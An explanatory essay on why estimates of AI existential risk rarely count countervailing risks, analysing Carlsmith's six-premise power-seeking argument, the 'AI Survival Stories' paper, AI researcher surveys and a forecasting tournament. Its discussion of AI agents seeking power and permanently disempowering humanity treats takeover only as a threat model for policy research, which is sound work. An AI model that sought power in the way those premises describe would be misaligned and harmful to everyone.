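# Why published estimates of AI existential risk rarely count countervailing risks

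## Gross, total and net estimates of existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have tried to estimate its probability. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, put it at one in ten over the coming century in his book *The Precipice* (2020). People often call such figures "p(doom)" and cite them when arguing over whether governments should slow the development of AI, monitor it worldwide or ban its most powerful forms.

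Most published estimates cover only the danger from AI itself. People who estimate this risk seldom add the dangers of the remedies. For example, a regime strong enough to stop AI research everywhere might also be strong enough to stay in power permanently. They also seldom subtract the dangers that AI might reduce, such as an engineered pandemic, which would remain as likely as before if AI were long delayed. The reasons for these omissions are hard to discuss without a few terms, most of which come from the study of much more ordinary hazards.

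### Target risk and countervailing risk

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies in health and environmental policy, Graham and Wiener named two kinds of risk. The target risk is the danger that a measure aims to reduce. A countervailing risk is a danger that rises, or stays in place, because of the measure.

One of their cases concerns drinking water. Chlorine kills germs but also brings some risk of cancer, so a regulator who looked only at cancer would want less of it. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, reports the chapter's conclusion that the extra waterborne disease would probably far outweigh the benefit of fewer cancers. The regulator's cancer estimate could be accurate and the decision still wrong, because the estimate covers only one of chlorine's effects.

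A countervailing risk can be an old danger that returns when a protection is removed, as with chlorine, or a harm caused by the protective device itself. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) applied "iatrogenic", the medical word for injuries caused by treatment, to regulation. One of his examples was American airbags. According to federal figures from 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and caused 19 deaths, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children.

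Graham and Wiener also sorted countervailing risks by the kind of harm and by who suffers it. They called the same kind of harm to the same people a risk offset, and a different kind of harm to those people a risk substitution. Their other two categories, transfer and transformation, cover harm to other people. An existential catastrophe affects everybody, so the relevant categories here are offsets and substitutions. If a ban in careful countries drives AI research to careless ones, the added risk is an offset, and an estimate of AI risk under the ban should include it because the danger is still an AI catastrophe. If a ban ends in permanent dictatorship, that harm is a substitution, and even a careful estimate will miss it if it counts only AI catastrophes.

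Wiener thought it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had helped more than it had hurt, and he warned that some claims about side effects were exaggerated. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz later complained that people using the framework look for a rule's incidental harms and overlook its incidental benefits. Wiener's standard was to choose the measure with the largest gap between the target risk it removes and the countervailing risk it creates. Both must be measured against what would happen without the measure, so for workers who clean up toxic waste, the countervailing risk is only the extra danger compared with the jobs they would otherwise have held. Better technology can reduce both risks at once. A "smart" airbag that spared children and saved more adults would do this, and a technical method that made AI reliably safe might do the same for AI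 risk, without a world police force.

### Three quantities

An estimate of existential risk from AI can be one of three different numbers, depending on whether it covers a single danger or the overall balance of risks. Let A be an existential catastrophe that AI causes, and X an existential catastrophe from any cause.

- The gross estimate is P(A), the probability of catastrophe from AI alone.
- The total risk is P(X), the probability of existential catastrophe from any source, AI included.
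- The net estimate is the difference in total risk between two courses of action. For the choice of whether to build advanced AI, it is P(X if humanity builds it) − P(X if humanity does not).

Some authors estimate gross risk assuming that somebody builds advanced AI, while others also account for the chance that nobody does. A forecaster who sees a 10% risk from advanced AI if it is built, and an 80% chance that it will be built, will publish 10% under the first convention and 8% under the second. Only the conditional figure, 10% in this example, is suitable for comparing building advanced AI with not building it.

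A little algebra connects the gross figure to the net one. Let O stand for existential catastrophes with causes other than AI. Assume that at most one existential catastrophe happens, and that AI cannot cause one if nobody builds it. Then:

net estimate = P(A if built) − [P(O if not built) − P(O if built)]

The term in brackets represents the countervailing risk. If other dangers are equally likely with and without AI, this term is zero and the gross and net estimates are equal. If the risk from other sources is 3 percentage points higher without AI, a gross estimate of 10% becomes a net estimate of 7 percentage points. If it is 12 points higher, the net estimate is −2 points, so building AI lowers the overall chance of catastrophe even though AI has a 10% chance of causing one.

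The bracket can also be negative, so a full count could put the net estimate above the gross one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that AI well short of human level could make other existential catastrophes more likely. For example, an arms race over AI could raise the odds of war between major powers. They granted that AI could also be a powerful tool against such dangers, but did not aim to weigh the benefits against the harms.

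Research on existential risk already includes the idea of a net figure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to found the field, refers to the enormous value of small reductions in "net existential risk" in the abstract of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012). He proposes a rule there, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", defined as any outcome without an existential catastrophe. That probability is 1 − P(X), so someone who follows maxipok values a cut in P(A), the risk from AI, only as far as it lowers the total.

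Ord supplied a way to measure contributions to that total. An existential risk factor, in his terms, is anything that raises the probability of existential catastrophe, whether or not it could destroy humanity directly, and a security factor is anything that lowers it. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he explained the measurement with an imaginary button that rules out war between great powers for a century. The size of the risk factor is the total risk as things stand minus the total risk after someone presses the button:

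contribution of F = P(X as things stand) − P(X without F)

Ord put the total risk for the century at one in six and guessed that eliminating the threat of great-power war would remove a tenth of it, or about one in sixty (1.7 percentage points). Contributions measured this way need not add up to the total, because they can overlap. If war would do its damage partly by making AI more dangerous, then removing either one removes some of the same risk.

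AI can take the place of war in this formula. The answer would then cover all of AI's effects on total risk, including any catastrophes it would have prevented. Ord's book defines the importance of an existential risk in a similar way. The passage, which appears in *A Critique of The Precipice*, a four-author post on the EA Forum, says that a risk's importance can usually be treated as the amount it contributes to total risk. The post then takes the common shortcut of comparing risks by their raw probabilities, so that a one-in-six risk from AI would outweigh a one-in-100,000 risk from asteroids by a factor of about 17,000. The shortcut does no harm for asteroids, since deflecting one changes little else in the world, but removing advanced AI from the next hundred years would change many other things.

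### Safeguard risk and forgone protection

Unlike any real policy, pressing Ord's button has no harmful side effects. A similar button for AI would remove the technology without treaties, inspectors or secret police. A comparison made with the button would therefore include the dangers that AI might have reduced, but not the dangers created by whatever governments actually had to do to keep AI from being developed. These two kinds of countervailing risk are distinct, and each needs a name.

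Safeguard risk is the new danger that a safeguard creates. A safeguard is anything that would prevent an AI catastrophe, such as a ban, a pause, global monitoring or a technical fix. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe could include some of these dangers. It covers permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches its technological potential, as well as extinction. One route to stagnation he mentions is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, so a ban that prevented an AI catastrophe and then never ended could qualify. In their chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp use a related term, "response risk", for the chance that the study of existential risk leads to recommendations that do humanity more harm than good. They see many historical precedents for this.

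Forgone protection is the danger that AI would have reduced and that remains if AI comes late or never. The chlorine case involved the same kind of danger. Bostrom gives a reason to take it seriously. He argues that a technologically mature civilisation would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, and so would be better at foreseeing and averting dangers.

Leaving out safeguard risk makes the future look too safe. A reader who sees a 10% chance of AI catastrophe may take the other 90% to be survival, but some of that 90% consists of futures in which the means humanity used to escape AI catastrophe ruined its prospects anyway. Leaving out forgone protection makes AI look too dangerous, because it treats the whole gross figure as AI's addition to total risk, without subtracting the risk of other catastrophes that AI would have averted. When the question is whether to adopt a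 particular safeguard, the two errors together make the world with the safeguard look better than it is, compared with the world without it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a global monitoring system would cut the risk of AI catastrophe from 10% to 4% but raise the risk of a lasting worldwide tyranny from 1% to 3%.

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
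| AI catastrophe | 10% | 4% | −6 |
| Lasting tyranny | 1% | 3% | +2 |
| Total | 11% | 7% | −4 |

The gross gain is 6 points and the net gain is 4. An advocate could truthfully say that monitoring removes 60% of the risk from AI, though it removes only 36% of the total risk in the table. The countervailing risk is 2 points rather than 3 because there was already a 1% chance of tyranny. That baseline might not be small, since AI could help a state watch and control its citizens. The sum treats the two catastrophes as mutually exclusive. If they were independent, the total would fall from 10.9% to 6.9%, and the net gain would still be almost exactly 4 points.

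Forgone protection reduces the gain a little further. Suppose that AI developed at full speed would have helped medicine cut the risk of an existential pandemic from 3% to 2%, but monitoring slows progress so much that the risk stays at 3%. Total risk is now 13% without monitoring and 10% with it, so the net gain is 3 points, half the gross figure. Monitoring is still the better choice, but on this measure it would stop being so if the two kinds of countervailing risk together exceeded 6 points.

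### What a forecast of total risk can and cannot show

Forecasters can't avoid these problems by estimating P(X) directly. Bostrom reported that figures of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the matter. An honest forecast of this kind already includes both effects, because the forecaster has to consider the chance that governments ban AI and the ban goes wrong, and the chance that AI arrives and prevents a pandemic. But the forecast is an average over all those futures, and nobody can recover the separate effects from it.

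Two forecasters could agree that humanity has an 80% chance of building advanced AI and that total existential risk is 10%, yet disagree about whether AI raises or lowers that risk. One might put the risk at 12% if humanity builds AI and 2% if it does not (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10), while the other puts it at 9% with AI and 14% without (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10). Their published forecasts would be identical, even though the first thinks AI adds 10 percentage points of risk and the second thinks it removes 5, so they should disagree about whether to ban it. To learn which of them is right about AI, one would first have to ask for the two conditional figures separately. Learning about a particular safeguard would require another question that describes it.

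Estimators seldom publish such pairs. There are four main possible explanations, and more than one could be true. First, many estimators split the case for AI catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities, and a chain of steps that leads to one outcome has no place for a different one. Second, people who answer a survey or enter a forecasting tournament generally estimate what the organisers ask them to estimate, and the organisers have asked about AI. Third, countervailing risks may be so hard to model that a careful person would rather leave them out than guess at the odds of a tyranny that no one has seen. Fourth, the estimators' own interests and mental habits may draw their attention to the danger they have chosen to work on and away from the dangers of stopping it.

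## Explanation one: a chain of premises has no place for other dangers

Premise decomposition splits the case for AI catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities to get the chance that every step comes true. The remaining probability covers every future in which at least one step fails and that particular catastrophe does not happen. The method does not distinguish between futures in which people live well with AI, futures in which a government stops AI and then never gives up power, and futures in which a pandemic kills everyone before engineers finish the technology.

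If the method causes the omission, it can happen without carelessness or bias. An author can think hard about each step and multiply correctly, yet still leave out the dangers of a ban because the calculation has no step for them.

### Fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers use two kinds of diagram to study accidents. A fault tree starts from a single accident, such as a tank explosion, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial mishap and works forwards. It forks at each safety device, depending on whether the device works, and every path ends in a state with its own probability and consequences.

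Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressure rises in a tank of poisonous gas. A relief valve opens 99 times in 100 and prevents an explosion. The escaping gas then passes through a filter, which fails 5 times in 100. A fault tree for the explosion gives a probability of 1%. An event tree gives a 1% chance of an explosion, a 5% chance of a poisonous cloud over the neighbourhood and a 94% chance that nobody is harmed. Both diagrams are right, but the fault tree leaves out the poisonous cloud, which forms only when the valve works. A plant manager who took 1% for the chance of a disaster would underestimate it by a factor of six.

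A chain of premises runs forwards in time like an event tree, but its author follows only one path to the end. Let p1 be the probability of the first step, p2 the probability of the second step if the first holds, and so on through n steps. The chain gives:

P(catastrophe by this route) = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Some futures leave the chain at step k, because the earlier steps hold and step k fails. Their probability is:

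b_k = p1 × … × p(k−1) × (1 − p_k)

These branches and the catastrophe add up to 100%. An estimate of total risk needs one more number for each branch: h_k, the chance that some other existential catastrophe happens in the futures that leave at step k. Then:

P(X) = (p1 × p2 × … × pn) + b1h1 + b2h2 + … + bnhn

Estimating the p's also fixes the probability of every branch. The h's are separate judgments about what happens after the escape, and the product can be calculated without them. A reader who takes one minus the product as the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe in effect sets every h to zero.

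### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is one of the most careful versions of this kind of argument. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk. His argument concerns AI agents that can make plans, understand how power over people would serve those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Such agents might have the wrong objectives, which could lead them to seek power in ways nobody intended and take it from humanity permanently.

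The table lists his premises in shortened form, with his probabilities. The last column follows from them by the formula for b_k.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Share of all futures that leave the chain here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 35.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13.0% |
| 3. Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 31.2% |
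| 4. Some agents in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8.1% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%.

Carlsmith published these figures in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new numbers for the separate premises. In late 2025, on his way to a job at the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the chance of the technology destroying humanity's future was in double digits. That figure has no end date and is not tied to the six premises, so it doesn't directly update the 5%. Even in 2021 he called his numbers unstable, because low and high inputs took the result from about 1% to about 40%.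 A reader in 2026 may also think such agents are certain to arrive. Replacing 65% with 100% for the first premise raises the product to 7.9% and makes every later branch about 1.5 times as large.

Safeguards enter the calculation mainly at premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected "warning shots", smaller incidents in which AI systems misbehave in alarming ways. Premise 4 can come true only if people respond inadequately to these incidents. He also thought that the systems might be too limited to do the damage premise 4 requires, and that companies and governments would have strong reasons of their own to avoid such serious failures.

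Carlsmith gave premise 5 a 60% chance of being false. By that point in the argument, AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, but he thought the world might still bring the problem under control. Companies could recall products, legislatures could pass laws, and governments could sign international agreements. He wrote that a sufficiently frightening failure could prompt extreme and globally coordinated responses, such as large-scale bans on certain automated systems.

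Together these two branches account for 15.4% of all probability, three times as much as the catastrophe itself. Carlsmith did not say how much of that he attributed to bans and how much to ordinary prudence or technical luck, so safeguards account for at most 15.4% at this stage. Their share across the whole chain could exceed that, because he also mentioned regulation and liability under premise 3 as reasons why companies might hesitate to use systems they could not trust. Some of that 31.2% therefore depends on government action too.

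In his discussion of bans, he wrote that high-profile accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and he called these reductions "plausibly net-harmful". He used the case as evidence that people sometimes hold back from a technology they have every incentive to pursue, which makes premise 5 less likely and lowers the final estimate. But the estimate has no term for the kind of harm he saw in the retreat from nuclear power. If governments overreacted to an AI accident in the same way, and did more damage than they prevented, the estimate would fall by the same amount as if they had responded wisely. A police state that made AI research impossible would lower it even further.

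Carlsmith judged how bad an end state would be only in premise 6. He considered whether humanity's permanent loss of power to AI might turn out tolerably, perhaps because the AI systems would create something of value themselves, and left a 5% chance that it would not be an existential catastrophe. An engineer using an event tree would make that judgment at the end of every path, but Carlsmith needed it for only one because his subject was what happens if AI takes over. If a world government bans AI and then rules for ever, one of the earlier premises is false, so he didn't have to judge whether that future is a catastrophe.

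The same holds for dangers unrelated to safeguards. Carlsmith wrote that humanity would probably gain the ability to build such agents unless a catastrophe, a deliberate choice or some other disruption of science prevented it. A nuclear war that ended industrial civilisation in 2040 would therefore make premise 1 false, and a forecaster who came to think such a war more likely would have to lower the AI estimate. Carlsmith also excluded futures in which AI works as intended but gives the wrong people too much power, so his figure is narrower than even the gross estimate, P(A).

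An appendix to the report restates the argument in positive terms to guard against framing effects. Premise 5, for example, becomes the claim that the power-seeking will not grow to the point where humanity loses power, with a probability of 60%. The result is a 95% chance of avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report". That wording is precise, but elsewhere in the report Carlsmith described the positive versions more loosely as "we'll be fine", and a reader could easily take the 95% that way. The 95% includes the nuclear war of 2040, the permanent world government and every other future in which humanity meets a different end.

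Carlsmith discussed the weaknesses of his method. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the final estimate. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, because AI might take power by another route, so he regarded his figure as a lower bound. These criticisms all concern whether 5% is the right probability for one catastrophe, and people could debate them for years without examining other dangers.

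The other branches matter more as the estimate of doom falls. The forecasting firm Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records in short-range forecasting tournaments, to assign their own probabilities to the six premises. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reported their median answers as 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40%, and their overall estimate as 1%. They were more confident than he was that powerful agents would arrive and that safe ones would be hard to build, but far more confident that the agents would then do limited damage. On their medians, the probability that premise 4 or 5 is the first to fail is about 41%, compared with 15.4% on Carlsmith's numbers.

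This figure is rough because medians for separate questions need not fit together, and multiplying these gives 0.2% instead of 1%. But the forecasters' comparatively optimistic estimate depends heavily on futures in which humanity builds agents that are hard to make safe and something then keeps them in check. Their 1% may cover nearly all the risk if that check is easy to provide and harmless, but if it is often a worldwide system of control, the risks of that system could easily be larger than 1%.

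### A ban as a survival story

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne listed the ways humanity could survive AI and asked how likely each was to fail. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, welcomed this as a reversal of the usual approach, in which people assume that humanity will survive and then look for ways it might not. The reversal is also a useful test of this explanation. If authors overlook the dangers of safeguards because they follow only the path to doom, then authors who study the paths to survival should notice them.

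The article starts from two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. It describes four survival stories, two for each premise. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to be a threat. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If there is no plateau, humanity can survive through alignment, where the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy it, or through oversight, where people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a reason.

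Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection and compare them to four coins. Humanity tosses the coins in turn until one lands heads, and perishes only if all four land tails. The probability of doom is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier layers have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of success, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

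They worked through several imaginary estimators, shown in the table below. The last column is the chance of no technical plateau multiplied by the chance of a ban, which gives the share of all futures in which a ban saves humanity.

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed | Humanity saved by a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 9% |
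| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 18% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 28.5% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 9% |

The paper does not commit to any one row. It rejects the strong optimist's numbers as unreasonably confident and argues that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of success above 75% to keep the risk below 5%, since 20% × 25% is 5%.

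In every row, a substantial share of futures depends on a ban that has to hold for thousands of years, the period over which the article defines survival. Governments might prohibit only systems more powerful than today's, but that boundary would be hard to draw, so the article also considers banning all machine learning, or even artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. It suggests that countries might cooperate as they do on chemical weapons, monitor the specialised chips that AI needs, or rely on taboos like the one against human cloning.

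In one route to a ban, rulers see that advanced AI would upset an order that favours them and "ban future AI development as a means to entrench their own authority". In another, an AI system wipes out half of humanity, after which, the paper suggests, the survivors would surely agree to a permanent ban. The calculation counts both outcomes as survival, just as it counts a ban that a well-informed public adopts after long debate.

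The definition of doom also excludes some dangers that AI doesn't cause. Cappelen and colleagues count three outcomes as a failure to survive: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy, in which AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. A loss of autonomy counts only if AI causes it. If a dictatorship took away the same choices to keep AI from being built, its subjects would appear in the table as people saved by a ban. Under Bostrom's broader definition, many such dictatorships could qualify as existential catastrophes.

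Looking at survival first therefore brought one of the dangers, the entrenched rulers, into the text. It did not affect the numbers, because every future still fell into one of two groups, destroyed by AI or not.

The critics who replied to the article raised similar cases. Vredenburgh suggested that humanity might survive at a permanently low level of welfare. In their December 2025 answer, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne thought this unlikely, but conceded that people might keep control of AI only by spending so much on it that they reduced themselves to subsistence. In the original scheme, that would count as a success for oversight. They also agreed that a race to build AI might lead the United States and China into nuclear war without either ever building a powerful system.

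Another critic, Leonard Dung, argued that the four stories leave out some ways of surviving, so the method can give only an upper bound on AI risk. The authors accepted this in principle but doubted that the overestimate was large. However, an upper bound on AI risk is not an upper bound on total risk, so 6.25% could overstate the chance that AI destroys humanity and still understate the chance that something does.

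### Narrow scope and missing end states

Neither Carlsmith nor Cappelen and colleagues claimed to measure total risk. Carlsmith said at the start that he was examining one specific worry about AI among many. He added that there were also many ways to be excited about AI, and that he would not compare the measures that might reduce the danger. Cappelen and colleagues told their critics that they had set out to study how humanity might survive AI, and had not tried to list every way it might fail to. Like the cancer estimate for chlorinated water, these narrow estimates are a problem only if someone bases a decision on them alone.

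This defence works well for Carlsmith's report, which stops short of advice, but less well for *AI Survival Stories*, which recommends strategies. It argues that people who take the ban story seriously should try to turn AI accidents into bans, and may have reason to prefer rules that punish companies after an accident over licensing rules that would prevent it. The consequences of a ban matter a great deal for advice of that kind. *AI Survival Stories* acknowledges the problem in two footnotes, which together contain most of what a net estimate requires. One says that the probability of doom given a particular strategy may be more useful for decisions than the overall probability, and the other says that advanced AI might reduce the chance of humanity's destruction by other means.

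A chain can also have more than two end states. A moderate optimist who believed that one ban in ten would end in permanent tyranny could easily split the 25% of futures in which a ban saves humanity into 22.5% without tyranny and 2.5% with it, and report the 2.5% beside the 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues described a similar extension. An estimator would remove from each survival story the futures in which something other than AI destroys humanity, calculate the overall chance of destruction, and subtract the non-AI part to get the risk from AI. They left this "as an exercise for the reader", and added that they saw no reason why it would support the strong optimist.

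The article's method calculates a version of total risk as an intermediate step toward a figure for AI alone. The form of the argument therefore cannot have prevented the article from reporting the broader number. There must be some other reason it favored the narrower one, and the most obvious is that the article was about AI.

Carlsmith's later work provides another test, because he wrote about the same danger for a different purpose. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he asked whether governments and companies should slow AI down, and he discussed countervailing risks at length. International restraint might concentrate AI development in a single project or coalition, giving it too much power. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. Enforcement by attacks on data centres could start a war between great powers. To be confident that nobody anywhere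 was doing secret research, governments would need a surveillance apparatus that he called "extremely scary in itself".

He also estimated the protection lost through delay. He assumed that dangers other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, or roughly 10% over a century, and that a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would remove that risk entirely. Each year of delay then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. Delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing control of AI by more than that, which he thought easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The same yearly rate would add up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years if nothing else lowered it, and the ban in *AI Survival Stories* has to last for several thousand years.

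Carlsmith still favoured building the capacity to restrain AI after counting these dangers, but they led him to reject the view that, whatever the rate of progress on safety, a pause is worth having even when the risk from AI is 1% or less. That conclusion can't be reached from the six premises, because they leave out the harms of delay.

The essay is good evidence that Carlsmith had been aware of these dangers, but it can't show that the chain kept them out of his earlier estimate. Between the report and the essay, he stopped multiplying premises, and he also moved from asking what might happen to asking what people should do. Either change could account for the difference. Even without a chain, the essay discusses the danger of a tyranny that grows out of restraint but gives no probability for it. Carlsmith wrote that evaluating the net effect on concentrations of power would get complicated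 and was beyond his purpose.

The form of the argument does explain how careful authors can describe a harmful remedy in the text and still publish an estimate that leaves out the harm. Carlsmith did this with nuclear power, and Cappelen and colleagues did it with rulers who ban AI to protect themselves. The form also explains why checking the premises does not reveal the omission, since every premise can be correct. But if chains of premises were the main cause, estimates made without them should include other dangers more often. In the same project in which they judged Carlsmith's premises, the superforecasters also estimated directly, with no steps to multiply, how likely an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI is by 2200 if AI of roughly human ability arrives by 2070. Carlsmith reported their answer as 6%. That estimate also covers only AI, because Good Judgment had asked only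 about AI.

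## Explanation two: surveys and forecasters answer the question they are asked

Many of the best-known estimates of AI risk, like Good Judgment's forecasts, come from surveys and tournaments in which the organisers wrote the question. If the question is about AI causing extinction, the right answer is a gross figure, however much the respondent has thought about tyranny, pandemics and war. Subtracting the pandemics that AI might prevent would make the answer wrong. The omission would then come from the organisers rather than the respondents. If so, similar people should give broader answers when organisers ask about catastrophe from any cause.

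### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in autumn 2023. The 2,778 researchers who took part, about 15% of those contacted, had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals.

AI Impacts wrote three questions about extinction and gave each respondent at most one. In the basic version, AI Impacts asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The second version replaced AI advances with people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a 100-year limit to the basic version.

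| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Every version of the question is about outcomes caused by AI, so a gross estimate is the correct answer to each. A researcher who feared that a ban on AI would lead to dictatorship had no reason to count that risk in the estimate, because AI advances would not have caused the dictatorship.

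However, the median answer to the question about loss of control was twice as high as the median answer to the basic question. It should have been lower, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. People could also use an obedient AI to build weapons that kill everyone. The same pattern appeared in 2022 with smaller groups, of 149 and 162 people. Perhaps a specific danger is easier to believe in than a vague one. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Respondents do react to wording, as the explanation requires, but they don't treat it as a precise definition. If AI Impacts had asked about extinction from any cause, the answers would not necessarily have equalled AI risk plus everything else.

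Nearly all the respondents also answered a broader question. AI Impacts told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked them to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, extinction). The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

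This is closer to a net question because it concerns AI's overall impact. A researcher who expected AI to prevent a nuclear war could count that as a benefit. But "extremely good" might also mean great wealth or an end to disease, so the answers don't show how much catastrophe respondents expected AI to prevent. AI Impacts also didn't ask respondents to give the same breakdown for a future without such machines.

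In the survey question that most resembled a real choice, AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. More respondents chose faster progress than slower, even though most had given AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction or something comparable. They may have expected faster progress to reduce other dangers or bring benefits worth the risk, or thought that speed makes little difference to safety. AI Impacts also told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption excluded one of the main countervailing risks of a slowdown, that careful developers would fall behind careless ones.

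The extinction questions have stayed narrow for a good methodological reason. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts keeps its wording almost identical from one survey to the next so that it can measure changes in opinion. Answers to a new question about total risk could not be compared with earlier surveys.

### An "unimpeded" version of the question

Kestin and Soares (2026) later borrowed the basic wording for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed people at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

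Kestin and Soares acknowledged that the added instruction may have pushed the answers above those of the AI researchers. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and there had been more than two years of AI progress since the earlier survey. Everyone at the event saw the same instruction, so its separate effect is unknown.

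The instruction removes an ambiguity, because people who answered the original question had to allow for the chance that governments would step in. Somebody who expected an effective ban would have given a low answer, even if they expected the ban to do great harm. With the instruction, the answer describes only a world without outside restraint, and the survey has no matching question about total risk if governments did intervene. Another question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% of the 89 agreed after the event. People can agree with that whatever they think of bans, surveillance or any other method.

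### AI risk and total risk in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the main question asked participants for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants also estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For both outcomes, the organisers asked separately about the total risk from all causes. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the experts' totals.

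| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |

The experts' AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists, while their totals come from experts in several fields, so the gap between the two is approximate. All the forecasts were made before the release of ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so their record so far gives no strong reason to prefer either column.

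The results support the idea that people answer the question they are asked. The superforecasters' median for catastrophe from any cause was more than four times their figure for AI alone. They gave nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance, nearly twice that of AI catastrophe. They also seem to have counted dangers that the organisers did not ask about separately. Their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes, although medians need not add up exactly.

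The superforecasters' figures imply a 0.62% risk of extinction from causes other than AI. This is the risk in the future they expected, which may well include advanced AI, rather than in a world without it. Even their total for extinction excludes the main safeguard risk, a world government that bans AI and rules forever, because the definition requires the population to fall below 5,000 and such a government would not cause that.

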